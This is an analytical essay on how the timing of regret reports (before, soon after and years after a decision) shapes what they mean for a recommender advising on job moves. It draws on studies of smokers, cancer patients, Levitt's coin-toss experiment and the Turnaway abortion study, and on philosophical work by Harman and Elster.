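Chun and colleagues explain this by distinguishing "cold" from "hot" regret. Before smoking, or long afterwards, people calmly compare what they do with what they want for themselves. Right after smoking, the comparison upsets them, which triggers the excuses that make up the psychological immune system. People with the strongest goals have the most to be upset about, so they defend themselves most and report much less regret than they predicted.

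The account fits the averages, but the researchers inferred the upset and the excuses from the regret ratings rather than measuring them. They also did not follow the same smokers from one hour to the next. Someone who last smoked yesterday may be trying to quit, and so may regret the lapse more than someone who smokes every hour. Adjusting for how often people smoked made no difference, but that would not account for an attempt to quit that began the day before. The researchers tested each later rating against the prediction, but did not directly test 4.15 against 5.03. By a rough estimate from the published figures, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

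Stager's lone workers, by contrast, felt less regret after ten minutes than they did immediately, perhaps because their task was over for good, whereas a smoker who wants to quit faces the same choice again within hours. Nobody has tested this, so it is hard to say whether an assistant that asks on the day of a failure will get an answer that is too high or too low. If Chun and colleagues are right, the answer will be too low for the users who care most, such as someone who had promised their family never to gamble with a steady income.

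### Things done and things left undone

Over years, the kind of decision may matter as well as the delay. In *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, Gilovich and Medvec (1994) argued that people are pained more by their actions in the short term and by their failures to act in the long run. A year later they offered several reasons. People do more to repair a mistaken action than a failure to act, for example by moving back, and they try harder to accept one they can't repair. After a missed chance, they imagine more and more good things that would have followed. They also forget how convincing their worries were, so staying put later looks like timidity.

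One of the original studies asked 32 people at bus stops and laundromats to compare their biggest regrets of action and inaction. For the past week, 53% regretted the action more, but for their whole lives, 84% regretted the inaction more. Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, repeated this with 2,600 visitors to a psychology museum in Chicago, who hung a card on one of two pegs to show which regret was greater. The share choosing the action was 58% for the last few days and 51% for their lives so far. This shift was in the predicted direction and very unlikely to be chance, but it was only 7 percentage points, and visitors split about evenly over which regret was greater over a lifetime.

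Richardson and Gilovich suspect, plausibly, that many of the visitors were children, who have had little time to build up lifelong regrets. HealthDay's *Older adults have fewer regrets, study says* describes research on adults aged 21 to 89 in which older people tended to regret missed chances more often than wrong actions. They also reported fewer and milder regrets from the past year, so two users of different ages may rate the same failed move differently.

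Other tests have had mixed results. Yeung and Feldman repeated four of the original studies in 2022. According to FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, three supported the pattern with weaker effects, but the fourth, in which people compared their own regrets from the two periods, did not.

Most of this research compares the size of different regrets at a given distance in time, rather than following one regret as it ages. If a person makes two disastrous moves and turns down forty invitations, the worst of the forty could easily outrank the worst of the two even if no regret changed in strength. Towers, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets*, examined strength directly. Adults named inactions more often among their life regrets, but rated their regretted actions as slightly more intense.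 Regrets over inaction did not seem to grow with time, nor did regrets over action seem to fade. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that a mover's regret of 6 will shrink by itself, or that a user who stayed will regret it more every year.

People may also mean something gentler by regret when they look back at a missed chance. Daniel Kahneman objected to the original theory because he thought long-term regrets over inaction were mostly wistful and not very troubling. He then studied the question with Gilovich and Medvec. *Varieties of regret*, their joint paper, reports considerable agreement after three studies of the emotions that go with each kind of regret. A rating of 5 for a job turned down long ago may therefore reflect less pain than a 5 for a recent failed move.

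### Regretting pleasure and regretting prudence

In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz (2006) propose that time also changes how people see self-control, so that regret over indulgence shrinks and regret over restraint grows. Someone who goes to a party instead of working feels guilty the next day, but the guilt fades. Someone who works instead feels virtuous the next day, and may notice only years later how many parties they have missed.

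In one of Keinan and Kivetz's studies, 124 students read about two people who had chosen between chocolate cake and fruit salad one day, one year or five years earlier, and judged who now felt more regret. In other studies, they asked people about their own choices between work and pleasure, and compared how students and former students looked back on a winter break. They conclude that regret over restraint does increase with time, and that the difference between doing and not doing can't explain the results. Judgments about strangers' regret over dessert are weak evidence of what anyone feels, so the studies of people's own choices matter more.

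The smokers who most wanted to quit reported more regret over a cigarette after an hour had passed than before then, which seems to contradict this. But the delay was two days at most, and Keinan and Kivetz exclude indulgences with severe consequences, such as long-term smoking and compulsive buying. The exception for buying may be too broad. *Debt-related regret and well-being in people resolving problem debts* (2025) studied people already in financial trouble. Among those who thought their own financial decisions had contributed to it, fewer than half of the regrets concerned spending, and many people expressed no regret at all for bad financial decisions.

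One user might move for pleasure, leaving a well-paid job to live by the sea, while another might move for financial security, taking a job with a better pension. If Keinan and Kivetz are right, the first will regret a failed move less as the years pass and the second will regret it more, so a difference between their ratings after five years would be weak evidence of which city was better. The assistant should record the reason for the move when the user makes it.

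The time frame also matters when the assistant asks about regret before a choice. Keinan and Kivetz found that people who thought about short-term regret leaned toward work and necessities, while those who thought about long-term regret leaned toward leisure and luxury. Asking "How much would you regret this next month?" could therefore lead the same user to a different decision than asking "How much would you regret this in ten years?", so the assistant should specify the time frame.

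### While the user can still go back

A user whose old employer would take them back may report a different amount of regret from one who can't go back. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) argue that people first try to change an outcome they dislike, and start making the best of it only when they can't. To test this, they ran a photography course at Harvard. Each student took 12 pictures that meant something to them, printed two, and had to give one up, supposedly for the project's files in England. Some students learned that they could swap the prints during the next few days, and others that their choice was final.

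Two or three days later, the students whose choice was final had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the one they gave up, than the students who could still swap (p = 0.03). Only one student asked to swap. About a week later, when nobody could swap, the difference remained but was less certain (p = 0.06). Other students, who only predicted their feelings, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

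Students who knew the choice was final may have chosen more carefully. So in a second experiment, people ranked nine art posters, chose between their third- and fourth-ranked posters, and only then learned whether they could exchange their choice within the next month. Fifteen minutes later, people with a final choice ranked their poster higher than before, but people who could exchange it did not. Gilbert and Ebert then described the experiment to 89 other students, and 66% preferred the version that allowed an exchange, which had left people less pleased with their poster.

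The two experiments measured liking in only 25 and 29 people, and nobody's poster had gone badly wrong. Gilbert and Ebert also suggest that shops allow returns because they know most dissatisfied customers will never make one, but they give no figures on returns or later regret. They accept that being able to change one's mind is valuable when people know little beforehand and could make a terrible mistake, such as when choosing a job or a place to live. So an assistant shouldn't advise a user to give up the right to return just to be happier with the new city.

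Psychologists disagree about how being able to change a situation affects regret. Papé and Martinez (2017) review the dispute in *Past and future regret and missed opportunities*. Roese and Summerville hold that regret lasts as long as people can still do something about it, since it prompts them to act, and that they rationalize once they can't. Beike, Markman and Karadogan hold that people most regret chances they have lost, because those who still have a chance feel hope, which softens regret. Summerville later proposed that both are right at different times. At first people most regret what they cannot correct, but the regrets that stay strong are those they could still do something about.

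On all three views, the assistant has the same practical reason to ask whether the user could still go back. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a drop from 5 to 3 means that the user has settled in or only that the old employer has filled the post.

### The job the user never saw

After moving, a user often has to guess how the other option would have turned out. Feiler and Müller-Trede (2022), in *The One That Got Away*, report four studies with 800, 599, 150 and 197 adults. People were more likely to feel regret when they never saw how the rejected option turned out than when they did, because they had overestimated it.

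The overestimate comes from how people choose among many options. Suppose that job offers are worth 50 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the user's estimates contain errors that average zero and also have a standard deviation of 10. If both follow a normal distribution and the user takes the offer with the highest estimate, the averages are:

| Number of offers | Real value of the job taken | Estimated value of the runner-up | Real value of the runner-up |
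|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.0 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 57.3 | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| 10 | 60.9 | 64.2 | 57.1 |

With ten offers, the runner-up usually scores so close to the top partly because the user overrated it. The user also overrated the job they took, but after some months there they know it is worth about 61 points. They still imagine the other job at 64, so they regret their choice even though the job they took is better by almost 4 points. If they could see what the other job is like, much of that regret should disappear.

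With only two offers, the effect reverses. The runner-up is then the offer the user rated lower, on average too low, so seeing how it turned out would make them think better of it. This could partly explain why earlier research found that seeing the forgone option increases regret. The user in the example had one offer and a job they already knew well, so they have little reason to overrate the old job in this way. A user who chose among ten cities is more likely to overrate the runner-up.

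The studies were fairly large, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. The participants were mostly white and based in the United States, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research uncovers a hidden source of regret*. The main lesson for an assistant is to ask users what they know about the option they gave up.

### Regret after treatment for cancer

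Doctors have asked about regret after much more serious decisions, often with the Decision Regret Scale. Patients rate how much they agree with five statements, such as "It was the right decision", and their answers give a score from 0 to 100. Researchers commonly count 0 as no regret, 1 to 25 as mild regret and anything higher as strong regret.

In the largest survey, Wilding and colleagues questioned more than 17,000 men in the United Kingdom 18 months after a prostate cancer diagnosis. *Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost* reports that 37% of them had no regret, 43% mild regret and 20% strong regret. In a Dutch study of 434 men, 23% had strong regret a year after treatment. Rates can be higher after harsher treatment. *Decision regret in patients with head-and-neck cancer undergoing radiotherapy* found strong regret in 39% of 192 patients.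 *Extent and Predictors of Decision Regret about Health Care Decisions* (2016), a systematic review, concludes that regret is often low but reaches high levels for some decisions.

The labels make regret sound more common than it may be. A patient who agrees with every favourable statement, but never strongly, scores 25 and counts as mildly regretful. Being neutral about one of the five instead would raise the score to 30, which counts as strong regret. Studies are also hard to compare because they use different scales and often leave out the actual levels, according to Healthy Male's *Why do patients regret their prostate cancer treatment*.

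Still, a sizeable minority of patients probably regret their treatment a year or more later, so people don't always get over a serious decision. An assistant can't tell from these figures how common regret is after a bad outcome, because they include patients whose treatment went well. If one patient in five has bad side effects, and nearly all of those patients regret the treatment but few others do, the overall rate of regret will be only about 20%.

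Regret also changes over time in different ways for different treatments. *Decision regret of cancer patients after radiotherapy* describes a large study in which Hurwitz and colleagues followed men with prostate cancer. The share who reported regret rose over time after radiotherapy and fell under active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer and treat it if it grows. Another study found that regret stayed fairly stable after localised breast cancer.

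The prostate results are the opposite of what one would expect from the photograph experiment, because radiotherapy is final while a man under surveillance can still choose treatment. But men who have radiotherapy differ from men under surveillance in health and in what they wanted, and some side effects of radiotherapy appear late. A man whose symptoms begin in the third year has learned something new about his choice, so it would be a mistake to treat his first answer as the true one. A user whose move failed may also learn something later, such as how much the gap in their pension contributions will cost.

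### Dates for the job move

Suppose the user's old employer has agreed to hold their post open for six months, and the new job goes wrong in the third month. No study has tested a follow-up schedule for a case like this, so the dates below are a judgment based on the evidence above.

| When to ask | Reason |
|---|---|
| One week after the job goes wrong | The user may need help. The rating shows their first reaction, which excuses or shock may distort. |
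| Two weeks before the old post closes | The user can still go back, so the answer can affect what they do. |
| Two months after it closes | Comparing this answer with the previous one may show whether the user feels differently now that the move is final. |
| One year after the job goes wrong | The user has lived through a full year in the new situation. The prediction before the move should name this date. |
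| Five years after the decision | Regret over a missed chance, or over too much prudence, may take years to appear. |

Users who decided to stay should also get the one-year and five-year questions, timed from the day they decided. Otherwise the assistant won't learn how people feel about having stayed.

Five questions may be too many for one person, and each answer could influence the next. The assistant could instead question each user on two of the dates, picked at random, and compare the average answers for each date. Random dates would also avoid the weakness in the online smoking study, where people who answered later may have been different from the start. Each time, the assistant should ask whether the user could still go back, what they have heard about the old job, and whether they have learned anything new about the move. If the user mentions important news between dates, such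 as layoffs at the old firm, it is worth asking again then and marking the answer as unscheduled.

Some users will not answer, and they may be worse off than those who do. In *Prevalence and determinants of decision regret in long-term prostate cancer survivors*, men who did not answer the questions about regret had a lower quality of life than those who did. By the fifth year, the assistant may be hearing mainly from people whose lives have gone well, so it should compare the one-year answers of users who still respond with those of users who have since stopped.

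## What low regret afterwards shows

Suppose the assistant asks on sensible dates, the user answers every time, and a year after the failed move their regret is steady at 2. They also say they are glad they went. The assistant has to decide what to tell the next person who asks about moving, and the 2 could mean several things.

### Four explanations of a low rating

A user who feels little regret about a job move that went badly may still have made a good choice, for example because staying would have been worse. If the move was a mistake, they may have adapted to it or rationalized it. They may also not know what they missed. A user who never hears that their old firm has since doubled everyone's pay has no reason to regret missing the raise.

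All four can be true of the same person. Different evidence would support each one:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The choice was good | Similar people who stayed do worse, in income or health as well as in their own opinion |
| The user adapted | Distress fades with time, even among people whose employer made them move and who have no choice to defend |
| The user rationalized | Their opinion of the old job falls although they have learned nothing new about it |
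| The user doesn't know what they missed | The rating changes once they find out how staying would have turned out |

A single rating can provide little of this evidence. Asking the user why they are glad could add more, but people's explanations of their own choices can be unreliable.

### Reasons for choices people didn't make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment on what the researchers call choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some rounds people then received the photograph they had picked and explained their choice. On three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected.

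People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps that people said afterwards they had noticed, the figure was at most 26%. Most people explained a choice they hadn't made. Someone who had picked a blonde woman but was handed a photo of a dark-haired one might say that they liked her dark hair. Others gave a reason that fitted their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of somebody solemn. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found them just as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards confirmed that people had missed the swaps and had not just been afraid to mention them.

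A confident, detailed reason is therefore weak evidence of why somebody chose as they did. But the experiment shows only that true and invented explanations can sound alike, not that ordinary explanations are usually false. It also concerned a choice that people made in seconds and had little reason to care about. By contrast, someone who moves to a new city remembers which one they chose, and after a year there they have plenty of real things to like or dislike about it.

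The risk is greater when the assistant asks why the user changed jobs. A user might say they had always wanted to work for a smaller company, when before the move they asked only about the salary. The assistant can check this if it recorded their reasons at the time. Even an accurate reason for being glad they moved wouldn't show whether they would have been just as glad if they had stayed.

### Would they have been content either way?

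Later endorsement is a person's statement, after the outcome, that they are glad of their choice or would make it again. This user endorses moving, but if they would have been equally content after staying, they would have endorsed staying just as warmly, so their endorsement cannot show which option was better.

Nobody can both move and stay, so this test has to compare groups. Suppose users who moved report an average regret of 2. If similar users who stayed also report 2, the ratings give no reason to recommend either option. If those who stayed report 4, the ratings favour moving, and if they report 1, staying. The movers' rating is the same in all three cases, so an assistant that asks only movers can't tell which case applies.

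Self-selection can distort this comparison too, so ideally chance would decide who moves.

Even in a fair comparison, two groups can be equally content although one is poorer or in worse health. One group may also be more content only because its choice is harder to undo. In Gilbert and Ebert's photography course, students came to like a print more when they couldn't exchange it. Often, a user who has moved can't get the old job back, while one who stayed can still resign. Movers may therefore report less regret even if they are no better off.

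### A coin toss for people who couldn't decide

Chance influenced some major decisions in an experiment by the economist Steven Levitt. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Heads generally meant making a change, such as quitting a job, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, and Levitt surveyed participants two and six months later.

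Because chance decided who got heads, the two groups should have been alike on average. Not everyone obeyed the coin. On important decisions, such as whether to quit a job, end a relationship or have a child, people who got heads were about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change. To estimate the effect of the change itself, Levitt in essence divided one difference by another:

effect of changing = difference in average happiness between heads and tails ÷ difference in the share who changed

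For important decisions after six months, his figures imply a happiness difference of about 0.24 points on a 10-point scale, which gives

0.24 ÷ 0.112 ≈ 2.1

His own unrounded estimate was 2.15. It applies only to people whose decision depended on the coin, because someone who would have quit however it landed adds nothing to the difference between the groups.

Levitt also asked whether people thought they had decided correctly, and whether they would make the same decision again if they could go back. He scored each answer 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for anything in between. These are the estimated effects of making a change:

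| What people reported | Important decisions | Less important decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decided correctly, after two months (0 to 1) | +0.46 | +0.29 |
| Would decide the same way again, after two months (0 to 1) | +0.29 | +0.22 |
| Happiness, after two months (10-point scale) | +0.55, could be chance | −0.07, could be chance |
| Happiness, after six months (10-point scale) | +2.15 | −0.08, could be chance |

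On important decisions, people whom the coin toss pushed into a change were more likely to endorse their decision than those it pushed against one, and by six months they were also happier. So the test can favour one option, in this case change.

On less important decisions, such as getting a tattoo or going on a diet, people who changed also endorsed their decision more, but they were no happier. They may have been justifying something they had gone to the trouble of doing. Or the decision may have been right without making their lives noticeably happier, as a good haircut can be. Either way, an assistant that treated endorsement as a measure of happiness would have wrongly concluded that these changes made people happier.

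People's endorsement of their decisions was only loosely related to their happiness. Across all decisions, believing one had decided correctly had a correlation of 0.18 with happiness at the same time and 0.10 with happiness four months later. For saying one would decide the same way again, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.03. Levitt reports that the correlations were somewhat higher for the most important decisions.

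Most people also said they would decide the same way again, whether or not they had made a change. On important decisions, the average score was 0.89 out of 1. On this question, people who changed and people who didn't differed by only 0.03 in an ordinary comparison, but by 0.29 when the coin was used to make the groups alike. An assistant usually has only the ordinary comparison, so it could easily conclude that the choice made no difference.

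Levitt considered whether people who had made a difficult change were deceiving themselves to avoid regret. Some participants had named a friend or relative who also answered surveys. For important decisions, people who had changed reported being 1.34 points happier after six months than people who hadn't, and the friends put the difference at 1.41. This makes pure self-deception less likely, though people can also hide their unhappiness from friends. The friends didn't say whether the decision had been right, and there were too few of them to check the estimates based on the coin toss.

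The participants were unusual in that many were fans of *Freakonomics*, Levitt's popular work on economics, and all were willing to use a coin toss to help them make a life decision. Levitt suggests that some may have used the coin to feel less responsible and so have less to regret. An assistant's advice might have the same effect, which would lower later ratings of regret even if the advice was poor. Levitt also collected only 8,159 surveys at six months, partly because the study ended before some were due. He found no clear sign that happy people were more likely to reply after heads than after tails on important decisions, but his test could have missed a moderate difference.

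The experiment also doesn't show whether people should move to another city, because after two months the coin had made no detectable difference to whether they moved. For quitting a job, the estimated gain in happiness after six months was 5.2 points, but the data are compatible with anything from about 0.7 to 9.7. The combined result for important decisions is good evidence that some people who are evenly torn should be readier to change, but it is a poor guide to any one decision.

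### Women who had an abortion and women whom clinics turned away

The Turnaway Study compared women who had a wanted abortion with women who were denied one. Between 2008 and 2010, researchers recruited women seeking abortions at 30 clinics in the United States. Some had the abortion just before the clinic's time limit, and others arrived up to three weeks too late. *Perceived abortion stigma and psychological well-being over five years* reports 452 women in the first group and 231 in the second. Researchers interviewed them every six months for five years. They didn't assign the women to groups at random, but a few weeks of pregnancy is a much smaller difference than the one between people who want an abortion and people who don't.

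Rocca, Kimport and colleagues (2015), in *Decision Rightness and Emotional Responses to Abortion in the United States*, followed 667 women who had abortions, including a group in the first three months of pregnancy. At each interview over three years, about 95% said that the decision had been right for them. The paper also gives a figure of over 99%, which is a statistical model's estimate for a woman with average characteristics, not the share of women who agreed. Women who had found the decision harder were less likely to call it right later, with the odds roughly halving for each step up a five-point scale of difficulty.

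People can think a decision was right and still feel bad about it. A week after the abortion, about a quarter of the women had mainly negative emotions, but 95% still thought they had decided correctly. Over three years, their regret, guilt, sadness and anger weakened, but so did their relief and happiness. Their regret therefore fell as part of a general fading of emotion, and they did not necessarily come to approve of the decision more.

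*Does abortion reduce self-esteem and life satisfaction?* found that the women whom clinics turned away felt more regret and anger at first than the women who had abortions, and less relief and happiness. Diana Greene Foster, who led the study, reports in her 2020 book *The Turnaway Study* that most of them still wished a week after the refusal that they could have had the abortion, but only a small minority did five years later.

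In the long run, most women in both groups seem to have accepted what happened, so their later answers can't show which outcome was better for them. The comparison isn't exact, because one group judged its own decision and the other said whether they still wished they could have had the abortion a clinic refused them. A mother may also find it hard to say she wishes she had ended the pregnancy that led to her child. Still, an assistant that heard only from the women who had abortions would conclude that having one is nearly always right, and if it heard only from the women who were refused, it might conclude that refusal does little harm.

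Other outcomes may help distinguish a good result from adjustment to a bad one. *Access to abortion and subsequent fertility preferences and reproductive outcomes in Nepal*, a five-year study of women who had sought abortions, found that those who received one were more likely to have later births that matched their wishes. This measure doesn't depend on whether the women approved of what had happened, though it covers only part of how well their lives went.

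Critics of the Turnaway Study have concentrated on who took part. Only 37.5% of eligible women agreed to join, and 85% of those completed the first interview. Of the women in the two abortion groups, 69% were still taking part after three years. Multiplying these gives

0.375 × 0.85 × 0.69 ≈ 22%

so nearly four fifths of eligible women are missing from the final answers. *Is relief the most common reaction to abortion?* argues that surveys based in clinics may miss the women with the most negative feelings. It cites a study of women in programmes for emotional healing after abortion, in which 85% reported regret, though it acknowledges that women in such programmes were looking for help. *The Effects of Abortion Decision Rightness and Decision Type on Women's Satisfaction* calls for finer scales than the Turnaway Study's question about whether the decision was right. It surveyed 1,000 American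 women aged 41 to 45 through an online panel, which pays volunteers small rewards and so has a selection problem of its own.

The missing women could change the figure a good deal. If 76% of them thought the abortion had been right, the overall share would be

0.22 × 95% + 0.78 × 76% ≈ 80%

The 95% is an uncertain estimate for all women who have abortions. But the overall share would drop below half only if fewer than about 37% of the missing women thought so, which would be a very large difference from the participants. Women whom clinics turned away may also have left the study for different reasons than women who had abortions, which would weaken the comparison between the groups.

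### Glad of the result, but wrong to choose it

The situation of the mothers in the Turnaway Study resembles a case that philosophers have discussed for decades. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when knowing that one will later be glad of a choice is a reason to make it. It often seems to be, as when she was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a movie, realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and took this as a good reason to work.

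But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby could reason in the same way. If she has the child, she will love it and be glad that it exists. Harman thinks she should still wait until she is older, and most readers will agree.

Harman denies that the girl's later gladness is a mistake. The mother may know that her life would have gone much better if she had waited and still reasonably prefer the life that has her child in it. She has come to love her child, and this makes it reasonable to prefer an outcome that she had no good reason to prefer before, even though she has learned nothing that she didn't know at fourteen.

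Harman therefore rejects a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be in a worse position to judge then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle is more plausible for beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to be true, and falling in love doesn't change what is true.

Suppose the user whose job failed has met a partner in the new city. They wouldn't undo the move, and their regret is 1. This is reasonable, but it gives no reason to move to the next user, who won't meet that partner and might meet somebody just as good at home.

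The girl would also be glad if she waited, because she would later love a different child. The same reasoning therefore supports both having a baby now and waiting, so something must be wrong with it. Harman argues that this doesn't explain the mistake. People tend to say in such cases that you can't go wrong, but Harman thinks the girl can. Comparing how she would feel after each choice can show that her later endorsement doesn't rank the options, but not that they are equally good.

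Choosing whatever would make a person gladdest doesn't help. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. If she had a fifth, the whole family would be considerably worse off, but she would love the child and be intensely glad of it. If she stops at four, she will be glad, but much less intensely. An assistant that ranked choices by how strongly people endorse them would therefore favour those that create strong attachments over those that are merely prudent, such as keeping a pension.

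Harman thinks expected gladness is usually good evidence. It is good evidence when what will make you glad also makes the choice better, as with finishing the paper. It isn't when the gladness would come from misleading information, from love for someone the choice brought into your life, or from no longer being able to identify with the person you would otherwise have become. So the assistant should ask what the user is glad about. Shorter hours would matter to anyone else who wants them, but the new partner benefits only this user.

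One could object that the principle fails only where love is involved, so its failure wouldn't affect most reports about jobs. Harman replies that once the general principle has failed, there is no reason to believe a narrower one that excludes love. But she accepts that gladness is usually good evidence, so the disagreement makes little difference to job moves that don't involve love.

Her more ambitious claim, which is harder to accept, is that a person can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about. Her example is parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby and later love the deaf adult as he is. The example assumes that being deaf is considerably worse than hearing, which many deaf people reject and she acknowledges is controversial. The case of the fourteen-year-old shows without this assumption that later gladness can be a poor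 guide for somebody still deciding.

None of these cases shows that it would be wrong to advise someone to move if they would be glad they moved and would regret staying. Comparing how the person would feel about both outcomes is therefore less vulnerable to Harman's criticism than asking only about the option they took, though she leaves open whether strong aversions could make even this comparison an unreliable guide. Her later paper, *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, discusses the worry that parents are unreliable witnesses about parenthood because they are glad that their own children exist. Similarly, people who have built a life in a new city may be unreliable witnesses about moving because they are glad of that life.

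The philosopher R. Jay Wallace considers similar cases in *The View from Here* (2013). He argues that people who wholeheartedly affirm something in their lives are committed to affirming whatever made it possible, including a decision they should not have made. The young mother can't wish she had waited without wishing away her child. But she had good reasons not to have a baby at fourteen, and her love for the child doesn't remove them. On this view, a person can be right to call a decision bad even if they don't regret it.

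Affirming one's present life probably doesn't require affirming everything that led to it. Someone who met their partner after losing a job can love the partner and still be sorry about how the firm treated them. Harman distinguishes two kinds of regret: wishing, all things considered, that one had acted differently, and recognising that there was something bad about what one did. The user with the new partner may have none of the first and plenty of the second, and the question "How much do you regret moving?" could refer to either. The assistant could instead ask whether they would undo the move, and whether they would advise somebody in their old position to make it. A user who answers no to both is glad of how things turned out but wouldn't recommend the choice.

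### Sour grapes

People may stop wanting an alternative because they have become attached to something new, or because they can't have it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social and political theorist Jon Elster compared the second case to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He called these wants adaptive preferences. They shrink to fit the available options through a process the person doesn't control, unlike the preferences of someone who deliberately trains themselves to want less. Elster argued against judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, because if people have stopped wanting what their society denies them, their satisfaction is weak evidence in its favour.

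The user could no longer return to their old job once the employer filled the post. If the user stopped liking the job that same week, without hearing anything new about it, Elster's account fits well. It fits less well if the user already preferred the new city while they could still return.

Elster also suggested a way to tell adaptation from learning. A preference learned by trying both options tends to last, while an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the situation does. If a user prefers the new city while living there but prefers the old one after moving back, their preference seems to depend on where they live. If they still prefer the new city after moving back, they have probably learned something about it. Users who moved and later returned could therefore be especially informative, though they are unlikely to be typical.

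This test can also mislead, because a person may have good reason to prefer whichever city their friends currently live in. A preference with a suspicious origin may still be correct, just as the fox who can't reach the grapes may be right that they are sour. Harman notes that the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes criticises the view that deaf people who prefer their own lives merely have adaptive preferences. Harman doesn't consider those preferences misguided either, but she denies that we can infer from them that being deaf is as good as hearing.

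### Contentment is still contentment

A good reply to this suspicion is that somebody who has got used to a new city and sleeps well there does sleep well, whatever the reason. Anyone who dismisses their contentment as adaptation is claiming to know their life better than they do. That claim is especially uncomfortable when it comes from a company's software, or when it concerns deaf people or women who have had abortions, whose accounts of their own lives others have often been quick to dismiss.

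The reply is right that an assistant shouldn't tell a contented person that they ought to feel worse. But it doesn't justify using that person's endorsement to rank the options, because if contentment counts however people reach it, the contentment of people who stayed counts too.

Suppose people who move and fail drop from 7 to 4 on a 10-point happiness scale, then recover to 7 within a year, while similar people who stay remain at 7 throughout. Both groups are equally happy after a year, but the movers' full recovery doesn't make moving the better choice, and their bad months count against it.

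Now suppose the movers recover to 8 only because they have lowered their expectations. Someone who fully accepts the reply should say that moving was better for them in the end, though the bad months still count against it. Elster would object that this reasoning could justify recommending almost anything, provided people learn to want little enough. Better data wouldn't settle this, since the two sides could agree on every rating and still disagree about what counts as a benefit.

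The assistant doesn't have to settle what low regret shows to be accurate with the next user. If the figures support it, the assistant can tell them that most people who moved are glad they did, and so are most people who stayed.

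## Choosing which report should govern a recommendation

The assistant still has to recommend something, even if most people are glad of whichever option they chose. Suppose the user asking today predicts a regret of 6 if the move fails, while earlier users whose moves failed report an average of 3 a year later. Part of the difference is forecasting error, which the assistant can try to correct. The rest may be a real disagreement between someone who is still deciding and people who have lived with the result, and more accurate ratings wouldn't settle whose view should count. Also, only the 6 comes from the person who has to make this decision.

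### Wanting an outcome and living with it

Economists use "utility" for how good an outcome is for somebody, but the word has had two meanings. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) call them decision utility and experienced utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or painful the outcome is while it lasts, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by utility in 1789. They imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he is equally willing to use either toaster. The two have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

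Neither report of regret fits these terms exactly. The user's 6 is closest to what Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin call predicted utility, a belief about how an outcome will feel. It affects decision utility if dread of regret keeps the user at home. The 3 is closest to remembered utility, a judgment people make afterwards. Experienced utility would be the sum of the movers' moment-by-moment feelings throughout the year, but nobody recorded those feelings.

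Health economists have argued for decades about a similar choice. Agencies that decide which treatments to fund need to know how bad each condition is, and they usually ask members of the public to imagine having it. People who have the condition tend to rate it as less bad. Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya (2013), in *Sick but satisfied*, note that typical surveys don't tell the public how living with the condition feels. The main argument for asking the public anyway, according to Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017) in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, is that the public pays for the care. That argument doesn't apply to a recommender, since its users usually pay for their own choices, but the same disagreement still arises between people who imagine an outcome and people who live with it.

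### If the prediction governs

The best argument for following the prediction is that the user has to make the choice and live with it, and that their prediction of regret can reflect their values as well as forecast their feelings. A user might rate their predicted regret a 6 because the move would mean leaving a sick father, which they might think wrong even if they expected to feel fine about it within months.

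Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe experiments that come close to separating the two. People thought about good and bad events in their past and whether their feelings had faded more than they would have predicted. Afterwards they rated quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated lower leg more highly. In another experiment, the researchers asked what risk of death people would accept, or how much of their life they would give up, to avoid one of four conditions. Thinking about adaptation did not significantly change their answers for any condition. People seem to have accepted that they would adapt, yet wanted to avoid the condition as much as before. However, questions about trading away years of life are strange, and careless answers could have hidden a small effect.

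Patients who have adapted to poor health would still give up a lot to be healthy. Loewenstein and Ubel's research team asked people with a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, to imagine that they had 120 months to live. Their moods were similar to other people's, but half of them would have given up at least 18 of those months to have normal bowels again. In other studies, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half their remaining years.

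Kahneman (2008), in *QALYs versus Experience*, gives a reason to doubt such answers. Asking patients about a colostomy makes them think about something they mostly forget, so they may exaggerate how much it matters. That could explain some of the 18 months, but half of one's remaining years seems a lot to attribute to the wording of a question.

The main difficulty with following the prediction is that it is often too high as a forecast. Kahneman argues that a sighted person asked to value blindness is expressing how much they fear it, and that this fear is a poor guide to what being blind is like. A single rating also mixes the person's fear with their values. If the user's 6 is partly dread of a bad month and partly loyalty to their father, halving it to correct for the dread also halves the weight given to the loyalty.

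### If the later report governs

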